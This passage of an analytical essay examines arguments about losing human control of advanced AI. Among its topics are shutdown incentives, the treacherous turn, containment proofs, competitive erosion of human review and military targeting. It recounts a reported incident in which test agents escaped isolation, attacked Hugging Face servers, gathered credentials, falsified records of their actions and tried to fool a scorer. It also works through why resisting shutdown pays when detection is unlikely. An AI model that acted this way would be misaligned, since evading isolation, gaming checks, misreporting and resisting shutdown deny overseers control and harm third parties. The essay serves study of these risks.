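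Even a working off switch may not be enough to keep people in control of an AI. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) discusses the requirement that a system follow a person's instructions without inappropriately influencing that person. An operator has very little control over a system that always obeys an order to shut down but can talk the operator out of giving one.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, says in *Control Inversion* (2025) that people have meaningful control over a system only if they can understand it, change its goals, limit its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that this level of control over superintelligence is essentially unattainable, even if the system is perfectly aligned. Elsewhere he asks readers to imagine being a new AGI that is completely loyal to its creator, a potted fern. The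 AGI can ask the fern only one question a week, so it has to make nearly every decision itself, and the fern is hardly in charge however well the AGI serves it.

*Control Inversion* also compares people to a chief executive who experiences time at one fiftieth of the company's speed. During the executive's eight-hour day, each employee does 400 hours of work, or ten working weeks. This is a good argument that people could not check every decision, but ordinary chief executives don't check every decision either. They set rules, hire auditors and dismiss managers who break the rules. The slow executive could do the same, or order the whole company to wait, as long as the staff still obeyed. The harder question is therefore whether a superintelligence would obey.

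### Why a capable system might resist

The argument that AI more capable than people would not obey them starts from how developers train AI. Training rewards what a system does, but this doesn't determine what the system aims at. An aim here is a result that the system's actions reliably push toward, whether or not the system feels anything.

Suppose developers reward a model whenever a program it writes passes a set of tests. A model that aims to write good programs and a model that aims to pass tests will earn the same reward and behave alike until there is a way to pass by cheating. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case in which an agent had to recreate a program. The agent gained access to the original, copied it into its answer and received a high reward. OpenAI found that cheating of this general kind became more common during one of its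 training runs, and that training then reinforced it.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI compare training an AI to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who liked sweet food because it gave them energy, and people then invented sweeteners that contain almost none. Nobody could have predicted this from the selection pressure alone. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the aims of advanced AI to be equally hard to predict, because developers grow a model by adjusting billions of numbers and never write its aims down.

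Aguirre, in *Couldn't we just turn AGI off*, repeats Bostrom's point that almost any aim gives a highly competent system reason to gain resources and stay switched on. For example, suppose a system has a 90 percent chance of completing a task if it keeps running, and a 10 percent chance that its operators will switch it off first. Blocking the shutdown would raise its chance of success from 81 percent to 90 percent, whether the task is curing a disease or counting grains of sand.

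Now suppose that operators will always switch the system off if they catch it resisting. If they would catch it half the time, resisting lowers its chance of success to 45 percent, so it does better to comply. If they would catch it only 1 percent of the time, resisting raises that chance to 89 percent. Resisting improves its chances whenever the risk of detection is below 10 percent. The same system with the same aim could therefore cooperate while it is weak and resist when it is strong, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn.

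Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that developers would have to solve the problem of control before a system became able to escape, because they could not correct the system afterwards. They compare this to a space probe, which engineers can't reach after launch. They expect anything like today's methods to fail, and everyone to die as a result.

The weak point is the assumption that completing the task outweighs everything else. A system with a strong aversion to interfering with its operators would comply even when it could get away with resisting. The argument therefore depends on whether training can produce this aversion and whether it would persist in situations unlike those in training.

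### What the impossibility proof covers

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; journal version 2021) proves that no program can always determine whether another program will harm people. This well-known theorem seems to settle, without any evidence about training, whether people could control AI more capable than themselves.

If a checker could always tell whether a program will harm someone, it could also tell whether any program finishes. Someone could add a harmful instruction to the end of any harmless program, and the combined program would do harm only if the original finished. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can tell in every case whether another program finishes, so the perfect checker can't exist.

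The proof doesn't depend on the system's intelligence. The same reasoning shows that no checker can always tell whether a program will delete a file, yet engineers regularly determine this for particular programs. The theorem also doesn't rule out a checker that sometimes answers "I can't tell". A developer could run only the systems that the checker cleared, which would reject some safe systems but would not let a dangerous one through.

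*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) draws a similar conclusion. If developers used only designs that always finish running, it would be possible in principle to compute whether a given system is aligned, though the computation might show that it isn't.

Alfonseca and colleagues reply that restricted programs would not help contain a superintelligence, because to help with problems such as epidemics and poverty it would have to be able to run any program and take in the state of the whole world. This may be true, but it is a claim about what would make a superintelligence useful, and the theorem does not establish it. The reply does point to a real difficulty, because nobody knows how to define harm exactly for a system that advises governments or talks to millions of people. A proof about such a system would probably cover only part of what matters, such as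 which computers it can reach.

Testing has limits too. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) defines a system as misaligned if it commits a single violation on any input, and no finite number of tests can rule out such a violation. If a system passes 3,000 randomly chosen tests, its failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent, but at that rate a system that takes 10 million actions a day could still fail on 10,000 of them. Even this estimate assumes that the system behaves in use as it does in tests, which would be false in a treacherous turn.

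Aguirre makes one of the strongest versions of the pessimistic case, but he accepts that developers might be able to build superintelligence that people control by using formally verified systems and expanding their abilities gradually and with extreme care. He thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current practice, so his case is mostly about how companies build AI now.

### The attack on Hugging Face

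The most detailed evidence about agents escaping their developer's control comes from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity problems. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access. Many of the problems were probably impossible to solve in the permitted way, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any OpenAI model.

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents did. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. These agents took control of some of its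 servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

METR found that most of the agents joined the attack to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. Early accounts described the attack as an attempt to steal answers, but METR found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours. They had read that the scorer would also check how they got the answers. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

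Some of this behaviour closely fits the argument for loss of control. Nobody asked the agents to collect passwords or take over servers, but such access was useful for what they were trying to do. Some agents collected access for the group even when it didn't help with their own tasks. At least 7 percent of the transcripts that METR examined contained false records of an agent's actions, although all the cases that it found were small and easy to spot.

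Other behaviour fits less well. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs, which is hard to reconcile with a drive for self-preservation. Others recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. One hesitated because the attack was unauthorised, but proceeded after another agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood, writes in a summary that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. They were mainly trying to deceive a scoring program.

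The incident also shows that a developer can be able to stop its AI agents without knowing that it needs to. The main attack took place from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to start stopping the test runs, and the next day, more than a week after the main attack began, it found that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI could also easily withdraw the main model involved, because it was a research model that no customer depended on.

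OpenAI argues that better safeguards would have made a large difference. It had run these tests without the protections in its public products. In similar tests it ran later, adding the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also says that its current monitoring, which reads the reasoning models write out as they work, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach.

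These results are encouraging, but they somewhat overstate how well the safeguards work. OpenAI had used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring, and a failure is easier to catch after it has been studied. A 100-fold reduction is also less reassuring when a company runs tens of thousands of agents and one agent's discovery can spread to the rest.

It remains uncertain how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances. METR and OpenAI agreed on the questions for METR's investigation, and these two were not included. OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although about 5 percent of the agents in the attack were copies of that model. METR saw no sign that the model lied, but could not rule this out. Forlini points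 out that OpenAI's own report omits the exact prompt the company gave the agents.

People also disagree about how close the incident came to something much worse. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) that it felt more than halfway to an AI takeover compared with the cheating of six months earlier. She thinks that within six months, agents will probably be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw more capable models into the group. Amodei fears that in 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet.

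Cotra's "halfway" is an impression that can't be checked against any scale. The agents did not have to survive a determined effort to remove them, which would be much harder than going unnoticed. One of her readers suggested a simpler explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task and found that communicating and hiding information helped. This is probably right, but it isn't reassuring. The argument for loss of control doesn't depend on any other motive, and a company whose servers are under attack has the same problem whatever the system intends. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* gives a similar answer to people who say that AI can't intend anything.

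### How well alignment training carries over

If training could make AI reliably avoid such behaviour, most of the argument for premise 5 would fail. Anthropic's research in 2026 gives some reason for hope. For *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour then fell to about zero on one test that put the models themselves in fictional dilemmas. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

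Training the models directly on cases like those in the test improved their scores on that test but not in separate audits. This suggests that teaching a model reasons can work better than training it on examples, at least for the models and situations that Kutasov and colleagues studied.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic sounded more cautious in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), writing that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two statements are compatible, because some methods may generalize well even if most do not, but a developer would then have to know in advance which ones do.

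Training can also carry over in unwanted ways. OpenAI trains some agents to work together through approved channels, and believes this led other agents to communicate through unapproved ones. The company now rewards agents for stopping when a task is impossible, and is building training tasks that teach them to distrust unauthorised instructions. These changes should make a repeat of the July attack less likely.

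For superintelligence, the training would have to carry over from situations where a system can't escape to one where it can. Researchers can give a system a fake opportunity to escape, but a sufficiently capable system might recognise that it is fake. Success in May's experiments is therefore real evidence that alignment is possible, but only weak evidence about the most important case, a superintelligence that can escape.

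### Whether intelligence brings power

Narayanan and Kapoor think the whole argument relies too much on intelligence. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish intelligence from power, the ability to change one's surroundings. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors of 10,000 years ago, but they are far more powerful because they have better technology and institutions. On this view, a very intelligent system has only the power that people give it or fail to keep from it.

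They recommend methods that engineers already use for other dangerous systems, such as giving a system only the access its task requires, monitoring it, and cutting it off automatically when something goes wrong. They also think a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to cause a disaster would first fail at simpler jobs, so nobody would trust it with important ones.

The July attack supports part of this. The agents exploited an internet-connected service that many of them shared. One of Cotra's readers asked why OpenAI hadn't used machines with no outside connection. With better isolation, the same agents would have had much less power.

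But the attack is also evidence against relying on people to limit what an AI can access. OpenAI had tested its isolation, and the agents got out by finding flaws that nobody knew about. A more capable system should find more of them. Complete isolation would solve this problem but remove most of the system's usefulness, since customers pay for agents that can act. The claim that dangerous systems would fail at simpler jobs first also doesn't hold for a treacherous turn, because a system planning one would do those jobs well.

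Narayanan and Kapoor's methods are probably enough to control systems somewhat more capable than today's, if companies use them consistently. Whether they could control a superintelligence depends on how many flaws remain and how fast people can find them, perhaps with the help of other AI. People might also hand over power voluntarily, which the next section discusses.

### Whether AI would want to dominate

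LeCun gives a different reason not to fear superhuman machines. Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, which he wrote with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, and that AI did not need to evolve. The Decoder's *Apex species humans remain in control as AI gets smarter* reports his point that the most intelligent people seldom run companies or countries. He thinks the urge to dominate comes from social life, so a machine would not have it just because it was intelligent.

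LeCun's argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that intelligence brings ambition. It doesn't answer the argument that a system may gather resources and resist shutdown because doing so helps with its task. The July agents took over servers without showing any instinct to dominate. They were willing to sacrifice their own runs, which suggests that LeCun is right about the survival instinct, but this willingness also made the group more effective.

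LeCun also thinks a takeover would require very bad engineering. Muehlhauser (2016), *Reply to LeCun on AI safety*, quotes a 2016 post in which LeCun compared such engineering to building a car with no brakes and a 1,000-horsepower engine that nobody can turn off. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he wants developers to build systems with explicit objectives and guardrails, and compares the result to the safety of aircraft. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he says a person would give such a system a desired state of the world, and the system would search for actions that lead to it. The guardrails would exclude plans that broke certain rules.

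This design would avoid one problem with training, because people would write the objective down instead of hoping that the right one emerged. But they would have to write it correctly, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom specify their objectives completely. A powerful search would also tend to find plans that obeyed the wording of a rule but defeated its purpose, which aircraft do not do. And aviation became safe partly because engineers could study crashes and try again.

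Russell proposes machines that are uncertain about what people want, which might help people keep control of them. Suppose a machine estimates that an action has a 60 percent chance of doing its user 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 units on average. If the machine asks first, and the user approves only good actions, the average rises to 6, so the machine has a reason to let the user stop it.

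The machine's reason to ask the user gets weaker as the machine becomes more capable. If the user judges wrongly 40 percent of the time, asking is worth no more than acting at once. If the machine is 95 percent sure that its action is good, it should ask only if the user is wrong less than 5 percent of the time. When the machine does know better, the user benefits if it goes ahead. But if it is confident and has misunderstood what the user wants, it will override the person who could have corrected it. Uncertainty is therefore a promising way to keep control of machines that know less than people do, but it is less reliable for superintelligence.

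### Whether careful building would be enough

Amodei holds that the danger depends on how developers build AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he rejected the first-principles argument that dangerous power-seeking is inevitable or even probable. He argued that real models are psychologically more complicated than that argument assumes and do not single-mindedly pursue a narrow goal. He still considered dangerous behaviour a serious risk. In his September essay, he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong otherwise.

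The July evidence partly supports him. The agents disagreed, got in each other's way and sometimes refused to take part, so they were not pursuing a single goal with perfect discipline. Their behaviour also changed a great deal with the instructions and software around them. Such ordinary changes should not have mattered so much if an inevitable drive for power explained what the agents did.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are more optimistic in *AI Is Easy to Control* (2023). They argue that developers can inspect and change every number inside a model, and can test it in as many invented situations as they like. Parents and governments can't do this with people, yet most people turn out reasonably well. A commenter on *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* objects that a superintelligence would still be a black box to people, and that its values could drift unnoticed as it became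 more intelligent.

Developers can see every number in a model without understanding what the numbers do, but for now they can also read the reasoning that models write out. The agents in July put great effort into falsifying records of their actions, yet METR found that they made little effort to disguise their reasoning. METR suggests that this may be because OpenAI tries not to reward or punish models for what they write there. If so, whether developers keep this source of information depends on how carefully they train their models.

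Yudkowsky and Soares would reply that lessons from weaker models may fail on the first system capable of escaping. Amodei's evidence is also less reassuring than his conclusion, since he acknowledges that Anthropic has had incidents like OpenAI's, though less severe. Such incidents at a careful company suggest that good intentions and present methods are not enough and that developers need time to find better methods, though they don't show that the problem is unsolvable.

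### What competition adds

If people can learn to control superintelligence, competition matters because it leaves them less time to do so. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is an 80 percent chance that a solution exists, and that if it does, researchers are equally likely to need any length of time up to ten years. If rivals reach superintelligence in two years, the chance of having a solution by then is 16 percent. If they take four years, it is 32 percent. If they take ten years, it is 80 percent, and further delay does not raise it.

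Researchers learn most from systems that are close to the dangerous ones, so extra time is most valuable just before superintelligence. That is also when competitors are least able to wait, because each expects the prize to be near. Aguirre's slow chief executive faces the same pressure, and could tell the company to pause until the reports made sense, but a competitor that didn't pause would get ahead.

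If there is no way to control AI more capable than people, competition only makes the loss of control happen sooner and makes it harder for anyone to stop before then. Yudkowsky and Soares think a solution may exist in principle but is far beyond present methods, so they want an international halt rather than a delay of a year or two. Amodei wants a delay because he thinks a year or two could be enough.

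The July attack doesn't show which of them is right, and it isn't clear that competition caused it. OpenAI says it ran the tests with fewer safeguards to find out what its models could do, and a developer with no rivals might have done the same. Competition has more effect on how a developer responds to such an incident. During its pause, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tested its safeguards. A company whose closest rival was a few weeks behind would find it harder to wait for the results of those tests.

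## How competition rewards handing decisions to AI

In the second version of the argument, organisations hand decisions to AI step by step because it decides faster or better than their staff, and those that hold back fall behind. At first, people check the AI's decisions. But checking takes time and money, and as the AI improves, the checks find fewer mistakes, so they become a formality and then stop. By the time anyone wants the decisions back, the staff who understood them have left and the work depends on the AI's speed. Organisations keep using the AI because they would lose too much to their rivals if they returned to human judgement.

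Each time someone hands a decision to AI, the choice can be sensible for them. But the argument also depends on AI improving without interruption until it makes most important decisions better than people do. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) finds this assumption in several similar accounts.

### Two companies, one of which checks

In a made-up example, two chemical wholesalers use the same AI to handle orders. An order earns $10 on average before the cost of mistakes, and each mistake costs the company $100. Having a person review an order costs $2 and catches nine mistakes in ten. Review also takes time, so if only one company reviews, it loses customers worth $1 per order to its rival.

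| AI's error rate | Both review | Neither reviews | It reviews, the rival doesn't | The rival reviews, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $7.50 | $5.00 | $6.50 | $6.00 |
| 3% | $7.70 | $7.00 | $6.70 | $8.00 |
| 1% | $7.90 | $9.00 | $6.90 | $10.00 |

The table shows what a company earns per order. At an error rate of 5 percent, a company earns more by reviewing, whether or not its rival does. At 3 percent, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both drop review, although both would earn more if a law required it. At 1 percent, review costs more than the mistakes it prevents, and neither company would want such a law. Review stops paying for a single company when the error rate falls below 3.3 percent, and for the two together when it falls below 2.2 percent.

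Rare disasters change the calculation for society more than for the company. Suppose the error rate is 1 percent, but one order in a million also causes $10 million of damage, mostly to other people, and review would prevent nine in ten of these disasters. Review is then worth $9.90 per order to society as a whole. But a company worth $2 million can't lose more than that, so review saves it only $2.70 per order, less than the $3 that reviewing alone costs.

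At 1,000 orders a day, a company that doesn't review has a 69 percent chance of going a year without a disaster. In such a year it earns about $1.1 million more than a rival that reviews, and the rival's owners may well conclude that their reviewers are a waste of money.

A company can also review only some orders. If the riskiest tenth of orders contain half the mistakes, checking only that tenth costs 30 cents per order overall and saves 45 cents, so it pays even at an error rate of 1 percent. Selective review could therefore last much longer than full review if the company can tell which decisions are risky.

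Restoring human review is harder than ending it. If a reviewer can check 100 orders a day, a company with 1,000 orders a day needs ten reviewers. Suppose it replaces them with AI, which lets it grow to 100,000 orders a day. To restore full review, it would have to find and train 1,000 people while its rival took its customers.

### Review at a real company

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of 802 developers at a software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double output within a year, measured in pull requests (proposed code changes). The average developer's output rose from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. The researchers attribute a rise of about 1.5-fold to developers' own use of AI, and can't tell how much of the rest AI caused.

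The company now had 3.1 times as many pull requests but only 1.5 times as many reviewers. People reviewed 68 percent of pull requests, down from 89 percent, while AI reviewed 84 percent, up from about 19 percent. Human reviewers also commented less often, on 21 percent of pull requests instead of 39 percent. In early 2025, about 11 of every 100 pull requests had no human review. By April 2026, there were 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and about 99 of those 310 had no human review.

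Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards, which suggests that the company lost little by checking less, as in the example with a low error rate. But reversals are a crude measure because they don't reflect security flaws that nobody has found yet or code that will be hard to maintain. The study is therefore evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it provides little evidence about rare disasters.

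The study also doesn't isolate the effect of competition, because the pressure came from an executive's target. It does show how delegation can spread from one task to another. Once AI wrote more code than people could read, the company used AI to read it too. Interviews in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) likewise suggest that a growing volume of code changes may push developers to adopt AI review.

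*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at open-source projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI. The share was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests that did, but this gap disappears when the figures are weighted by contributor, so a few heavy users may account for it. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially strong signs of automation, the share reviewed by people fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

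The software company has delegated a lot but has not lost control. To resume reviewing 89 percent of its pull requests, it would need about 31 percent more human reviews, which would be expensive but not ruinous.

### Natural selection among AI systems

The example treats the AI as fixed, but competition also affects which AI systems companies use. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the systems that spread will tend to be ones that take power from people. He relies on three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin gave for natural selection:

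- Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
- Retention: each generation resembles the one before it.
- Differential fitness: some variants spread faster than others.

Natural selection can act on AI agents without genes. The agents differ in their instructions and abilities, developers build new models from old ones or copy a rival's methods, and customers buy more of what works.

Hendrycks's main example compares an agent that must never break the law with one that must only avoid getting caught. The second has more options, so it will sometimes make more money. If 1 percent of the agents in an industry follow the looser rule and their numbers grow 10 percent faster in each generation, they become the majority after 49 generations, even if nobody wants this. That would take about four years if companies replaced their agents every month. An agent that is awkward to switch off can also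 spread, because its owners keep putting off replacing it.

Hendrycks cites the history of AI as evidence that selection already works against safety. Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that its engineers could inspect. Developers later moved to systems that learn for themselves, which are more capable and much harder to understand. This shift is a good example of people giving up some control for performance, though it doesn't show that the newer systems seek power.

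The three conditions establish that selection will happen, but not which traits it will favour. That depends on what customers, courts and regulators reward. If fines and lost customers made the rule-breaking agents spread more slowly than the others, the same process would remove them. Selective breeding, for example, made dogs more obedient than wolves.

Hendrycks also calls any behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an AI at people's expense, whether or not the AI intends anything. This often includes automating someone's job. By that definition, selfish AI will almost certainly spread, but much of it won't threaten human control. His argument is strongest where buyers can't see the selfish behaviour, because they can't select against deception they don't detect, and an agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is. He accepts that unprecedented coordination could prevent the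 competitive struggle, and proposes limits on what AI can do and institutions that encourage cooperation.

### An economy, a culture and a state that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that large institutions serve people partly because people vote, strike and choose what to buy, and partly because the institutions can't work without them. AI that replaces human work would end that dependence and weaken the influence people have through votes, strikes and purchases. The argument doesn't require AI systems to be selfish.

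Consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of American GDP, and about 60 percent of GDP pays for labour. Companies make what people want because people can pay for it, and most people earn their money by working. If AI did the work, wages would shrink, and companies would have less reason to produce things for people. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that give it up. They also expect people to stop learning skills that AI seems likely to take over, which would make the change harder to reverse.

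Culture depends on people in a similar way. An ideology that destroys its believers usually disappears with them, which limits how much harm ideas can do. If AI systems produced, selected and passed on most ideas, that limit could fail. A small example is "Sydney", an emotionally volatile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People wrote about it so much that it entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then elicit it from other companies' systems.

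Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped produce public education and wider political rights, and that a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Oil states are a partial comparison, since many governments that live on oil revenue are not very accountable to their citizens. But Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. So good institutions can outlast the need that helped create them, at least for some decades and while citizens still work.

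The three changes would reinforce each other. A company that profits from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying against laws that would protect workers. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have less and less influence over the economy. In the worse one, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy, and some people can no longer afford necessities.

This account of incentives is plausible, but it depends on AI replacing nearly all human labour rather than a large part of it. It also leaves out how hard people might fight back while they still have votes and savings. Kulveit and colleagues reply that economic power would by then shape politics and opinion, and say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

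### The weakest step

*Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, makes it easier to see where the argument could fail. In this version, AI becomes much better than people at making decisions, so people give it most of them. It can also manipulate situations to take over decisions that nobody gave it. People therefore lose control of the future, which turns out badly by human values.

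The summary's main counterargument is that people don't generally become disempowered by owning software that far outperforms them, even when it makes many "decisions" for them. Autopilots fly most of each journey, but the airline decides where the planes go and can ground them all. The step from AI making most decisions to people losing control is therefore the weakest in the argument, unless something prevents people from taking the decisions back. If AI manipulates people into leaving it in charge, the argument is again about systems that resist correction.

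Unless AI manipulates people, only the disruption and expense of taking decisions back can stop them from doing so. Both can be very large, as when nobody on a power grid's staff can run it without AI, but they depend on earlier choices, such as whether to keep training engineers. Competition makes such precautions hard to keep up, because a company that pays for spare staff every year looks inefficient until it needs them.

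### Choosing targets in the war on Iran

Armies have the strongest reasons to value speed. In the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026, American forces used Palantir's Maven Smart System to choose targets. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines satellite images, radar signals and intercepted communications, suggests which unit and weapon to use, and can produce a new target list minutes after an attack. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said such tools let leaders make decisions "faster than the enemy can react".

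On the first day, an American missile hit a primary school in the city of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The school had once been part of a military compound, and the targeting data had not caught up with the change. Accounts of Maven's part in the mistake conflict:

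| Account | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Former military officials and others, March | Human analysts missed the school, an error that AI would have been less likely to make |
| Three sources who spoke to CNN, July | Officials ignored repeated warnings to check old intelligence, for "expediency" |
| Bloomberg's report on the Pentagon inquiry | Bad intelligence, old images and excessive use of Maven all contributed |

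The March account comes from Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's account, and *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine* summarises Bloomberg's. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). The Pentagon had not published its findings by late November.

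The accounts could each be partly right. People may have left old data in the system, Maven may have turned it into a recommendation, and officers may have approved the strike without checking. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision. That would satisfy a rule that a person must approve every strike, but the person may not have had the time or information to refuse.

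Competition for speed explains only part of this failure. Spending an hour on each of the first day's 1,000 targets would have taken 125 people one eight-hour shift. That is a small number for the American military, although the full database of possible targets was much larger. Analysts could also have checked the school long before the war, since it was a fixed site that satellite images had shown behind its own fence for about ten years. A moving missile launcher, by contrast, may escape during an hour's delay.

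It isn't clear that this kind of delegation wins wars either. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory, and nearly nine months later Iran was still fighting. In *Maven's dawn*, Shabibi (2026) analysed earlier American strikes in Somalia and found no evidence that introducing AI had reduced civilian harm. But armies may keep delegating because they believe it helps. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) notes that the Pentagon made Maven a formal long-term programme in March 2026. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that using more AI is one proposed remedy for the failures at Minab.

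### Objections, within a country and between countries

People can delegate decisions to AI and still keep control through law and ownership. Shareholders let managers run a company but can dismiss them, and a court can shut the company down. This objection is strong within a country that has working courts and several suppliers of AI. It is weaker between countries, because no court can protect a government from a rival that takes advantage while the government returns decisions to its officers. The government still owns its systems and can switch them off, but a shutdown it could tolerate in peacetime may be disastrous during a war.

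The objection that buyers select for obedient systems is strongest when the rivals are states. A government has even more reason than a company to avoid AI that might disobey, since a disobedient army could overthrow it. But it matters whom the systems obey. According to Klare, after Anthropic refused to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, the United States barred the company from providing services to its military and recruited OpenAI and others to replace it. This shows that a government can still replace an AI supplier, even during a war, but in this case the buyer selected against limits on its own power. Obedient AI would keep rulers in control, but it could reduce their need for the consent of citizens and soldiers, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

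Rules can also require every competitor to review its AI's decisions. In the example with a 3 percent error rate, such a rule pays for itself, and at 1 percent it can still prevent disasters whose risk companies would otherwise ignore. The rule need not require a person to review every decision. After automated trading helped erase nearly a trillion dollars from the value of American shares within minutes in May 2010, regulators introduced automatic pauses for shares whose prices move too fast. Because the pauses applied to everyone, no trader lost business to a rival by stopping.

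This remedy is least likely to hold between rival states. A country can detect a nuclear test from far away, but it can't see whether a foreign officer studied a target for an hour or approved it in a second. Each side would suspect the other of cheating, and both would have a reason to cheat in a fast war.

States can still agree to leave decisions to people where speed gains them little. In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country can inspect the other's command system, but each has its own reasons to keep people in charge. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike can wait for a person to check such a warning.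 If better sensors made submarines easy to find, as Aschenbrenner expects, waiting would become much more dangerous.
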